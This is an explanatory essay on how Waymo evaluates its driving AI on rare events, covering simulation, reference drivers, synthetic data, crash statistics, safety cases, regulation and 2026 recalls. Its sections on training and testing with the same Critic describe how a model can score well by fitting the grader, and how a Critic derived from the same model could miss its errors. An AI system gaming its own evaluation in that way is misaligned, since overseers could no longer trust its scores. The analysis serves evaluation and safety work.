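Suppose this cycle repeats ten times a second, and the test is the 40 mph run on a normal road with the elephant 45 metres ahead. The car travels 9 metres in the half-second before the brakes act, which takes five cycles. Braking takes three seconds, or 30 cycles, and 27 metres. The car therefore stops 9 metres from the elephant after 35 cycles, and a program can then score the run.

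Waymo hasn't described its own loop in this detail. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs real streets with Gaussian splatting. AlpaSim stores the road surface, the lanes and the tracks of other road users separately from the images. The scoring program uses this geometry to check whether the car collides with anything, leaves the road or drives in the wrong lane, and to measure its progress along the route.

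A scene generated only from text has no such record, so the scoring program would have to find the elephant in the generated lidar data. If the engineer placed the elephant using a layout, the program can use that position instead, but only if the model drew the elephant there. Otherwise, the Driver could avoid the elephant in the images and still fail for driving through the elephant's position in the layout.

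### Detecting the hazard as well as avoiding it

A simulation that models only objects' positions, like most runs in Carcraft, gives the car the elephant's position and tests only whether the car avoids it. Sensor-level simulation also tests whether the car detects the elephant, and how soon.

In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 50,000 real driving clips and tested it on trucks carrying large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole truck from behind. It found one of the 99 labelled examples (1.0%). A simulation of positions alone would have given the planning software the location of every truck, so a car that could detect almost none of them could have passed.

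A simulation of positions alone also can't test the slower, Gemini-trained part of the Driver, because that part works from camera images. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane, the positions would show only a stopped vehicle.

Simulating positions takes much less computation than simulating images, however, and Waymo says its Foundation Model supports both. Engineers could run all 240 elephant tests with positions, then use generated sensor data to rerun the tests where detection is likely to decide the result. The best candidates would be the 18 runs in which an extra half-second of delay makes an avoidable collision unavoidable.

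### What counts as a pass

No traffic rule covers driving around an elephant, so engineers have to decide what counts as a pass. Checking only whether the car hits anything isn't enough. That test would fail every version of the Driver in the 90 runs where no driver with a half-second delay could avoid the animal. It would also pass a car that swerved blindly into the oncoming lane, as long as the lane was empty.

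Requiring a safe stop works for the elephant on an otherwise empty road, but in a flood the car might stop where the water is rising. Requiring the car to drive legally is useful in most tests, but sometimes the only way to avoid a collision is to cross a solid line.

According to Waymo, its Critic judges driving on safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth progress through turns and comfortable braking. These criteria can conflict in a rare event, since an emergency stop for an elephant is uncomfortable but correct. Waymo hasn't said how the Critic weighs them, but it says that the Critic, combined with calibrated driving data, can "precisely measure the Driver's quality in any scenario." That is hard to accept for a never-seen event, because the fleet has no data from such an event to calibrate the grade.

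Another option is to compare the Driver with an attentive human in the same situation. This accounts for unavoidable crashes, because the human would crash too. Waymo (2022) introduced NIEON for this purpose, a simulated driver that is never impaired and always has its eyes on the conflict.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared the Waymo Driver with NIEON in simulations based on ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In each of 16 conflicts, the simulated driver had to respond to somebody else's dangerous move. The Waymo Driver prevented 12 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%.

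A difference of two collisions in 16 conflicts could easily be chance. The injury figures are more persuasive, because Scanlon and colleagues report a lower risk with the Waymo Driver in every simulated event. NIEON is also a demanding standard, since no real person is always attentive. But all 16 conflicts came from crashes human drivers had already had, so they provide little evidence about never-seen events.

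### ReD, a simulated careful driver

NIEON mainly models when a person reacts. Its successor, ReD (Reference Driver), also models what the person does next. Waymo developed ReD with Delft University of Technology and introduced it in June (Waymo, 2026).

ReD is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep surprise low. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, explain how it works. The simulated driver doesn't know the exact distance or speed of the car ahead. It perceives how large the car looks and how quickly that size is growing. For a car of width $w$ at distance $d$, approaching at relative speed $u$, these are roughly

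$$\varphi \approx \frac{w}{d}, \qquad \dot{\varphi} \approx \frac{w\,u}{d^2}$$

At twice the distance, a car's apparent size grows only a quarter as fast. The simulated driver can't register growth below a threshold, so it takes longer to detect braking by a distant car than by a near one.

It then imagines many possible paths for the other vehicle. At first it favours those that obey the rules of the road, but if the other vehicle breaks a rule, it gives more weight to further violations. At each moment it also measures how badly its current plan is likely to turn out. This measure is the surprise, $s$, and it adds up over time:

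$$E_t = E_{t-1} + \lambda\, s_t$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how quickly surprise accumulates. When $E$ reaches a threshold, the simulated driver looks for a new plan. It compares a limited number of options, balancing the risk and severity of a collision against staying in lane, keeping its speed and avoiding harsh braking or steering.

In one of the paper's examples, two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph), 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front brakes. ReD takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking and another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to brake. Moving the foot from the accelerator to the brake takes 0.2 seconds, so ReD starts to slow down after 1.4 seconds.

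Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three kinds of conflict: a car ahead braking suddenly, an oncoming car entering the driver's lane, and a car turning right into the driver's path at an intersection. They tuned the model by hand to match people in the first two and kept the settings unchanged for the third.

The intersection test compared 96 simulated runs of each of two variants with the first responses of 26 people in a driving simulator. The model's median reaction times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of the people's. Both the model and the people usually avoided the turning car if it had first waited at the stop line, and often hit it if it hadn't. This is good evidence that the model can predict human responses to a new conflict between two cars.

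The model matched people less well when the oncoming car only partly entered the lane, typically steering at least half a second later than they did. Its reaction times also varied less than people's, probably because every run used the same settings.

Because ReD is realistic, it is an easy standard to meet in some situations. When the oncoming car headed straight for the driver, most people crashed, and ReD crashed in 82.3% of its runs. A robotaxi that crashed in three-quarters of such runs would do better than this version of ReD. ReD's collision rate fell to 51.6% when it could evaluate ten times as many plans, so better planning can prevent some of these crashes, and engineers might reasonably expect a computer to do that planning.

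Waymo's announcement gives no scores for the Waymo Driver against ReD. It says ReD could be applied automatically to thousands of scenarios, including uncertain ones, but the published tests all involve one other vehicle. The simulated driver assumes that the other vehicle won't respond to its actions. It also perceives movement properly only for objects straight ahead, so it would need changes to handle an elephant walking in from the side. It would need some expectation of how elephants move too, because it predicts movement by assuming a vehicle that steers like a car.

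The published model doesn't cover tornadoes. It doesn't represent how weather or lighting affects what a driver sees, and a tornado doesn't follow lanes as another vehicle would. Even if researchers extended the model to include these effects and tornadoes, they could hardly check it against real drivers. For such an event, engineers would probably have to agree in advance on which outcomes are acceptable, such as turning back before the road becomes impassable.

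### Keeping training scenes out of the test

Waymo both trains and tests the Driver in simulation, using the Critic's grades as training rewards. If $\phi$ stands for the Driver's adjustable parameters, $S$ for the simulator's scenes and $C$ for the Critic's grade, training looks for

$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{e \sim S}\left[\,C(\text{run}(\phi, e))\,\right]$$

which is the highest average grade over the simulated events $e$. A test that uses the same scenes and the same Critic measures exactly what training has already pushed up. The Driver may have learned to avoid large animals in general, or it may have learned that on this particular street the elephant always stops halfway across. Both would earn a high grade.

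Engineers can tell these apart with a held-out set of scenes that they never use in training. These scenes have to be different enough from the training scenes. Moving the elephant five metres down the same street hardly changes the problem, so it would be better to hold out whole streets, and perhaps whole animal species.

Liu and colleagues tested their video generator on new moments from streets it had trained on and on streets it had never seen. All five generated views were worse on the unseen streets. For one side camera, the image-match score was 15.3 decibels on familiar streets and 13.3 on new ones, so the squared pixel error was about 60% higher on the new streets. The two sets contained different scenes, so part of the gap may have a cause other than the streets being unfamiliar.

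A held-out set also becomes less reliable if engineers keep using it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of the software would each pass 90% of rare events in the long run, and their failures are unrelated. On 100 held-out scenes, the best of the 20 would typically pass 95 or 96 by luck. Engineers therefore need a fresh set for the final decision.

Even fresh scenes from the same simulator share its faults. If simulated drivers always brake in time, the Driver can learn to cut in too closely, and no number of new scenes will reveal the problem. Testing on recordings, on a closed course or in a different simulator is more likely to reveal it.

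Waymo's December post says the Critic automatically builds evaluation datasets, but doesn't say whether the company keeps them out of training. It also says that when the Critic flags poor driving on the road, Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the Driver on them and checks the fix in simulation. If that check uses the original event, passing it shows that the Driver can now handle that event, but is much weaker evidence that it can handle similar ones.

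### Does training on synthetic rare events help?

Liu and colleagues tested whether generated video improves driving. Their system starts with video from one front camera and generates the views that a car's other cameras would have recorded. They used the generated video to fine-tune Alpamayo R1, a driving model from NVIDIA, then tested the model in AlpaSim. This separates training from testing better than using the generator for both, because AlpaSim creates its images by a different method.

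The table shows AlpaSim's overall score, where higher is better, with the collision rate in brackets. The second column is the fairest baseline, because the last three models also trained on the 10,000 random clips.

| Event | Original model | + 10,000 random clips | + rare clips, generated side views | + rare clips, real side views | + generated side views, more sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
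| Complex intersections | 0.457 (71.4%) | 0.659 (25.0%) | 0.747 (0%) | 0.743 (0%) | 0.699 (12.5%) |
| Cyclists | 0.534 (50.0%) | 0.670 (0%) | 0.662 (0%) | 0.688 (0%) | 0.689 (0%) |
| Uncommon vehicles | 0.575 (50.0%) | 0.733 (0%) | 0.717 (0%) | 0.758 (0%) | 0.765 (0%) |
| Work zones | 0.683 (50.0%) | 0.936 (0%) | 0.935 (0%) | 0.938 (0%) | 0.950 (0%) |
| Average | 0.534 (58.8%) | 0.716 (11.1%) | 0.748 (0%) | 0.764 (0%) | 0.748 (5.6%) |

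Most of the rise from 0.534 to 0.748, which Liu and colleagues emphasise, came from the random clips. The rare clips with generated views added only 0.032 to the average, and all of that gain came from intersections. Scores for the other three kinds of event fell slightly, and the random clips had already eliminated collisions in those events.

The results may also come from far fewer events than the 53 the paper mentions. The averages and percentages in the table fit a set of 18 events (eight intersections, six uncommon vehicles, two cyclists and two work zones). If so, the drop in the collision rate from 11.1% to zero is a difference of two events. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test events out of the clips used for fine-tuning.

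The last column shows the results of adding clips from a public Waymo dataset, again with generated side views. Results improved for three kinds of event but got worse at intersections, and some collisions returned. Results at intersections also got worse when the researchers used real side views, so faults in the generated video probably weren't the cause. More rare events helped only when they resembled the ones in the test, and the added Waymo clips had no police officers or workers directing traffic at complex intersections, while the NVIDIA collection had 62 such clips.

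Alpamayo was also a fairly weak starting point by later standards. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that a much smaller model, trained in under a day on eight processors, outscored Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. A stronger driving model might gain less from the same clips.

Cheng and colleagues report a much larger improvement, though in detection rather than driving. They had fewer than five clips of trucks carrying trees from hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings. They adapted their world model by training a small add-on with equal shares of these clips and ordinary traffic, leaving the original model unchanged. They then generated 500 ten-second clips of such trucks and added them to the detector's 50,000 real clips.

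The detector's success rate on the trucks rose from 1.0% to 69.7%, or from 1 to 69 of the 99 labelled examples. Its score on ordinary objects hardly changed, moving from 66.7% to 66.8%.

Because there are so few clips of these trucks, the 99 test examples may come from the same footage the team used to adapt the world model. The paper doesn't say that they were separate. If they weren't, the generated clips could have taught the detector to recognise those particular trucks. The team also didn't test training the detector on the few real clips repeated many times, so it is unclear how much the variety of the generated clips helped.

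Both experiments started from recordings of the rare event. In OpenLongTail, the front view was real and the generator supplied only the side views. The results are therefore stronger evidence for converting dashcam video, or producing variations on a few real clips, than for generating an elephant from a text prompt. Cheng and colleagues also generated a tree-carrying truck by editing it into a single image, without adapting the model to the rare clips. This is closer to Waymo's elephant, but they show only example pictures and leave closed-loop tests to future work.

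### One model in three roles

Waymo adapts the same Foundation Model into the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic, so they could share errors that make a rare-event test too easy to pass. Suppose the Driver handles 100 rare events badly. If the Critic's errors are unrelated to the Driver's and it misses one bad run in ten, 10 bad runs go undetected. But if both misclassify the same strange objects, the Critic might miss eight in ten, leaving 80 undetected.

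A collision is less likely to go undetected when engineers specify the scene's layout. If the layout places an elephant in the lane, a simple program can check whether the car hit it, even if neither the Driver nor the Critic recognised it. Real drives and scenes generated from text alone don't come with a record of where objects are.

Waymo wrote in its August post that without a robust Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework." A Critic derived from the same model as the Driver only partly solves this problem. Waymo could measure how often the Critic misses the Driver's mistakes by having people grade a random sample of runs, including ones the Critic had approved, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

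Waymo's other safeguard is a validation layer in the car, which can block a dangerous path and which Waymo calls independent. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued that systems without such guardrails can't meet the company's safety standard because even the best AI models hallucinate. Axios pointed out that standards like these also favour Waymo over newer rivals. Thirumalai's point about hallucination is reasonable, but it also applies to the Critic and to the validation layer, which Waymo describes as AI-based.

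The layer should catch many planning errors, such as a path that runs into a detected elephant or a turn too sharp for the car's speed. Whether it would catch a path into an elephant the Driver had failed to detect is less clear. According to the December post, the Foundation Model produces "signals for trajectory validation", and its list of objects supports the safety checks. If that list omits the elephant, a path through the elephant may look clear. Waymo doesn't say whether the layer has its own way of detecting objects.

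ReD is a more independent check in one respect, because it is based on a theory of human behaviour and a few hand-set parameters rather than on the Foundation Model. In a simulation with known positions, it could show that a careful person would have braked when the Driver didn't, even if the Critic had approved the run. For now, ReD works best in conflicts between two cars, where Waymo also has the most real driving data for comparison.

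## What simulated results add to 200 million driverless miles

Waymo's February post reports nearly 200 million driverless miles and billions of virtual ones. The two totals can't be added together, because engineers choose how often each kind of event happens in simulation. They could put an elephant in every virtual mile, whereas cars on the road encounter events only as often as they naturally occur.

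In the grid of 240 elephant runs, the simulated failure rate depends heavily on the mix of road conditions. A car with a half-second delay and no other fault would hit the animal in 90 of the runs, or 37.5%, but the grid has as many icy roads as normal ones. If 97% of real encounters happened on a normal road and 1% each on slush, snow and ice, the same car would hit the animal in 25.5% of them. On ice alone, it would do so in 50%. Converting any of these figures to a crash rate per mile would require knowing how often elephants stand in the road, which the grid doesn't measure.

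Even the size of the simulated total is uncertain. In August, Waymo wrote that its Critic examines "millions of road miles traveled each week (and tens of billions in simulation)". The tens of billions could be a weekly figure or a running total. Driving 20 billion miles a week at an average of 20 mph would require about 6 million virtual cars running around the clock in real time. Simulations that track only positions can run faster than real time, so a weekly figure can't be ruled out. But the "billions" in February seems to be a total, and Carcraft's 2017 pace of 8 million miles a day would have produced about 26 billion miles in nine years. Because Waymo doesn't specify which it means, the number shouldn't be quoted as a weekly figure.

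### The crash record

The latest figures on Waymo's safety page cover 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June 2026. Of these, 92.1 million were in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

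| Crashes involving | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts here are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes, and the intervals are calculated from those counts, treating the human benchmark as exact. The interval for serious-injury crashes is the widest because Waymo had only three.

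Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. The other two rows have no such correction, which probably makes the comparison slightly less favorable to Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is an earlier, peer-reviewed comparison at 56.7 million miles.

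The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Sixty-four of Waymo's driverless crashes met that standard, in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024.

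That is 68% below the human rate in the same areas, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% lower (68% to 89%), very close to Waymo's own figure. The agreement is reassuring, but both analyses rely on mileage and crash reports that Waymo provides. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on very few miles.

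IIHS president David Harkey concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers", according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The evidence supports both his conclusion and the limit he places on it.

### What the averages leave out

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it is a lower standard than matching an attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a deployment "safe". *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that a lower average risk isn't enough, and also weighs legal and ethical considerations. A fleet that prevents nearly all crashes at junctions could still drive badly around fire engines, with little effect on its average risk.

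In Waymo's own data, most of the improvement over the benchmark comes from ordinary conflicts. For the distance Waymo has driven, the benchmark predicts 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 against a predicted 169, perhaps because a car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it. Rare events such as tornadoes and encounters with elephants contribute almost nothing to the predicted or actual totals.

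Differences in where and when the cars drive are harder to remove. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Without mileage figures by speed limit, nobody can say how much of Waymo's advantage this explains. Waymo doesn't adjust for time of day either, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Analysts have also objected that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026).

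Empty cars also lower the injury rate, even if the driving is no safer. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashed cars had nobody inside. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good argument against the claim that empty cars explain most of the reduction.

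The gaps matter more for rare events. The five areas get no appreciable snow, so we can't learn much about driving in snow from Waymo's miles or the human benchmark. Waymo also doesn't report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers are involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, which would be about six over Waymo's distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been in only two, the difference could be due to chance.

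### What a fleet can prove about one rare event

Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles without meeting a particular kind of event. If encounters are independent and happen at a true rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of meeting none is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

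By the rule of three, if the fleet has not encountered an event in 200 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate is one per 67 million miles. At the June total of 271.3 million miles, the bound is one per 90 million. An event therefore isn't negligible just because the fleet hasn't encountered it, especially once the fleet drives billions of miles.

A fleet would meet a once-per-100-million-mile event twice in 200 million miles on average, and the chance of never meeting it is $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%. Even if the fleet met the event twice and handled it well both times, that would prove very little. A Driver that fails in three-quarters of such encounters would still handle both well 6% of the time. At 95% confidence, two clean encounters rule out only failure rates above about 78%.

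Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 encounters without a failure, because $0.99^{300}$ is just under 5%. At one encounter per 100 million miles, that means 30 billion road miles. In an earlier safety update, Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million, the test would take about 144 years. A larger fleet would finish sooner, but Waymo would replace the software many times along the way, and encounters with an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one.

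### Multiplying exposure by the chance of failure

A simulator can supply 300 encounters without waiting for them. To turn the results into a risk on the road, engineers have to combine them with exposure, meaning how often the car meets each kind of event per mile:

$$R = \sum_k \lambda_k\, p_k$$

Here $R$ is the number of failures per mile, $\lambda_k$ is the number of encounters with event $k$ per mile, and $p_k$ is the chance that the Driver fails in one encounter. Simulation can help estimate $p_k$ but not $\lambda_k$, because the engineers decide how often the event appears in simulation.

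Suppose the Driver passes 300 simulated encounters with the event that happens once per 100 million miles. This bounds its failure rate in the simulator at 1%. If that bound also held on the road, the event would cause at most one failure per 10 billion miles. But if the simulator could understate the failure rate by 5 percentage points, the bound on the road would be 6%, or one failure per 1.7 billion miles.

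| Clean simulated runs | Bound inside the simulator | Bound on the road, with a 5-point gap | Road miles per failure, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 300 | 1% | 6% | 1.7 billion |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 2.0 billion |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5.01% | 2.0 billion |

After the first few hundred runs, more runs add almost nothing. With only 300 runs, narrowing the gap between simulation and reality from 5 percentage points to 1 would lower the bound to 2%, or one failure per 5 billion miles. Billions of simulated miles therefore add less evidence than one might expect, and it matters a lot that Waymo hasn't published a measured gap. For a never-seen event, the gap is partly a judgement based on similar events, such as encounters with simulated and real deer, so the 6% isn't a true 95% bound.

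The calculation also assumes that the 300 runs resemble a random sample of real encounters. If they were all versions of the same elephant on the same street, they would be closer to one test than to 300.

### Where the exposure figure comes from

For a never-seen event, the fleet's logs give only an upper limit on how often it occurs, calculated with the rule of three. Multiplying that limit of one encounter per 90 million miles by the 6% failure bound gives at most one failure per 1.5 billion miles. This is far lower than the human benchmark of one serious-injury crash per 4.7 million miles. But the encounter limit applies to the five areas where Waymo collected the miles, and it would be a poor guide to how often the cars would encounter elk in Denver.

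A better estimate of exposure needs outside data, such as weather records or wildlife counts, which are rarely simple to convert. For instance, records of animals hit by cars omit encounters in which the driver stopped in time, so using them directly would underestimate exposure.

A single storm can affect many cars at once, so the rule of three has to count storms instead of cars. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles a year in a city where records show one tornado in the service area every ten years. If 50 cars are close enough to be affected when it arrives, the fleet averages 50 encounters per 200 million miles, or one per 4 million. Yet there is a 37% chance that those 200 million miles include no tornado. The 50 cars also run similar software, so they could all make the same mistake within minutes of each other.

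But the company can reduce this exposure by pausing the service when forecasters issue a tornado warning. For some rare events, a good rule about when not to drive may improve safety more than many successful simulations.

### The events nobody listed

The sum contains only the kinds of event that someone thought to include. Suppose it omits 1,000 kinds, each of which happens once per 10 billion miles. Together they would happen once per 10 million miles, so in 271.3 million miles the fleet would probably have met about 27 of the 1,000 kinds.

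Unlike simulation, the road record can put an upper limit on the danger from the 1,000 events without anyone having to name them. If the Driver had a serious-injury crash in half of these encounters, it would have had about 14 such crashes by June. Waymo's figures imply three from all causes combined, so the record rules out a rate that high, at least in the five areas. It couldn't rule out a 6% rate, which would produce only one or two crashes.

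Engineers can also use road data to estimate how often new kinds of event will appear. If they sort 1,000 unusual encounters into kinds, and 80 kinds appear exactly once, the chance that the next unusual encounter is of a new kind is about 80 in 1,000, or 8%, by the standard Good-Turing estimate. This works only for events encountered on the road, because the frequency of new kinds in a simulator depends on what engineers choose to simulate.

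Some researchers try to make simulated driving more like real driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes simulated traffic in which each vehicle has some probability of neglecting other cars, traffic lights or signs for a while. The developers set those probabilities using five years of crash data from Michigan, so that the types and frequency of simulated crashes match real ones. Because crashes are still rare, the simulator multiplies the probability of each predicted collision by 3,000. Each such collision should count as only about one three-thousandth of a crash in the final estimate.

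*TeraSim* (2025), for example, ran about 6,000 tests of the planning module in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated everyday traffic. It estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The simulator gave the module the true positions of everything around it, so the tests didn't cover detection.

This is a crash rate per mile, which a collection of chosen scenes can't provide, but it depends on good records of how often people make each mistake. Those records exist for distracted drivers at junctions. Nobody knows the original probability of meeting an elephant, so it can't be multiplied by 3,000 or used to correct the result afterwards.

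### What a safety case needs from simulation

A company still has to decide whether to put the car on the road, and it normally sets out its reasons in a safety case. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, defines a safety case as a formal explanation, with supporting evidence, of how a company determines that a driverless system is safe enough.

For the elephant, the safety case might claim that the risk from large animals is acceptably low. Three hundred clean runs would support the part about the Driver's behaviour. The company would also need evidence that the simulated animals are realistic enough and that real ones are as rare as it assumes. Without both, no number of runs would be enough to support the claim.

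Published standards leave much of this argument to the company. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) lists UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, and ISO 34502, an international framework for scenario-based testing. UL 4600 calls for a safety case but doesn't specify how well the car must drive.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, is more specific about simulation. It allows virtual tests if the manufacturer shows that its tools are credible, which is assessed by their capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Accuracy is the hardest of these to assess for a never-seen event, because there is no real data to compare the simulation with.

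*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that the EU regulation and UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule on automated driving, both use "absence of unreasonable risk" as the standard for safety and take human driving as the baseline. The review adds that it remains unclear how companies should deal in practice with anything beyond net accident statistics, a gap that includes rare events.

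The UN's vehicle-regulation forum went further on June 24, 2026, when it adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. The rules consist of a UN regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185, and a global technical regulation. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need a safety case and a safety management system.

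The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft technical regulation relies on safety assurance instead of explicit performance metrics. The regulation puts significant weight on the credibility of testing, combines simulation with track and road tests, and requires periodic internal and external audits. The forum's draft guidance also covers frameworks for judging a simulator's credibility, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. A company that wanted to rely on a 5-point gap would therefore probably have to justify the number itself.

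Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the United States endorsed the new framework, along with the EU, the UK, China, Japan and Canada. But American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the rules may affect Waymo sooner in Europe, where it plans to start in London and Munich. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, called the rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology".

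### How Waymo decides that a version is ready

Waymo can use simulation at several points in its safety method. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company reviews before a release. They range from cybersecurity to compliance with traffic rules, and three are most relevant to generated events.

Waymo tests collision avoidance against benchmarks such as NIEON and sets a minimum score for each group of scenarios. A generated wrong-way driver would fit easily into these groups, but an elephant would fit less well because the published groups involve other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users.

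For another criterion, Waymo predicts collisions per million miles and compares the rate with a human benchmark. The prediction combines collisions and near misses from testing and past operations with simulated counterfactuals of those events. Because the counterfactuals start from real events, they keep some connection to how often such events happen. Including a fully invented elephant scene in the rate would require a separate estimate of how often cars encounter such a scene.

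Never-seen events fit most naturally in the high-severity assessment, which evaluates how well Waymo's tests cover foreseeable situations that could cause serious injuries, how the Driver performs in them, and how quickly new ones are still emerging. But Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo prioritises these situations by frequency, so encounters with elephants would rank low. Their paper appeared nine months before Waymo announced the World Model, so it doesn't show how much weight Waymo now gives generated scenes.

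The paper leaves out the numerical targets, and Waymo doesn't combine the twelve results into one figure. Favarò and colleagues write that a fully quantitative total of risks from so many sources "is not currently achievable". Technical specialists report on each criterion, a steering committee makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to make this decision.

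Using judgement is reasonable when the total is unknown, but it makes the quality of the evidence harder for outsiders to assess. The safety case's reviewers are independent of its developers, but they also work for Waymo.

Simulation is most useful in this process when the Driver fails. One failed run can reveal a fault that engineers can reproduce and fix, and Favarò and colleagues say a single event has blocked a deployment. A clean run is weaker evidence because the simulator may have made the test too easy.

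The safety board can also limit its approval, since it sets how many miles the fleet may drive, how to divide them between cities and how gradually to introduce the new version. At the earlier bound of one failure per 1.7 billion miles, a cap of 50 million miles would keep the chance of a failure from that event to about 3%. The cap limits the harm from an error in the safety case while Waymo gathers more evidence, but it doesn't make the Driver better at avoiding elephants.

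After the release, a monitoring team watches for new hazards and can suspend part or all of the service. Monitoring is useful because, as Waymo wrote in its August post, driving without a human reveals situations that simulations might "unconsciously smooth over". But the team can detect such a hazard only after a car encounters it on a public road, as happened before Waymo's safety recalls in 2026.

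## What the roads tested in 2026: floods, closed lanes and police signals

The events behind Waymo's 2026 recalls were much more ordinary than those in most of its February clips. Cars drove into flood water, entered freeway lanes closed for roadworks, and failed to stay stopped for police officers directing traffic. The table lists these recalls and a December 2025 recall over school buses.

| Filed | Vehicles | Fault | Response |
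|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while a school bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out | Software update, finished November 17, 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water on faster roads but didn't stop | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | Software update from June 16, plus operational changes |
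| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | Freeway pause while Waymo works on a remedy |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update, finished November 6 |

The vehicle counts cover every car with the affected system. Only a few of those cars actually did what the recall describes.

### The flood in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. Navarro and Clayton (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek. Another empty Waymo car had become stranded in flood water in the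 same city earlier that month, so this kind of event had been seen before.

The car had detected the water, so the fault lay in what it did next. A car that may be approaching a flood has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let $q$ be the chance that the water is too deep, $L$ the harm from driving into deep water, and $c$ the harm from stopping for a harmless puddle. Stopping is the better choice when

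$$q\,L > (1-q)\,c$$

If driving into deep water is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop once $q$ exceeds about 1%. On a fast road, a car behind may run into the stopped car. If that makes a needless stop ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to about 9%. Waymo hasn't explained how its software made the decision, but a trade-off like this would fit the fault it reported, which concerns only "higher speed roadways".

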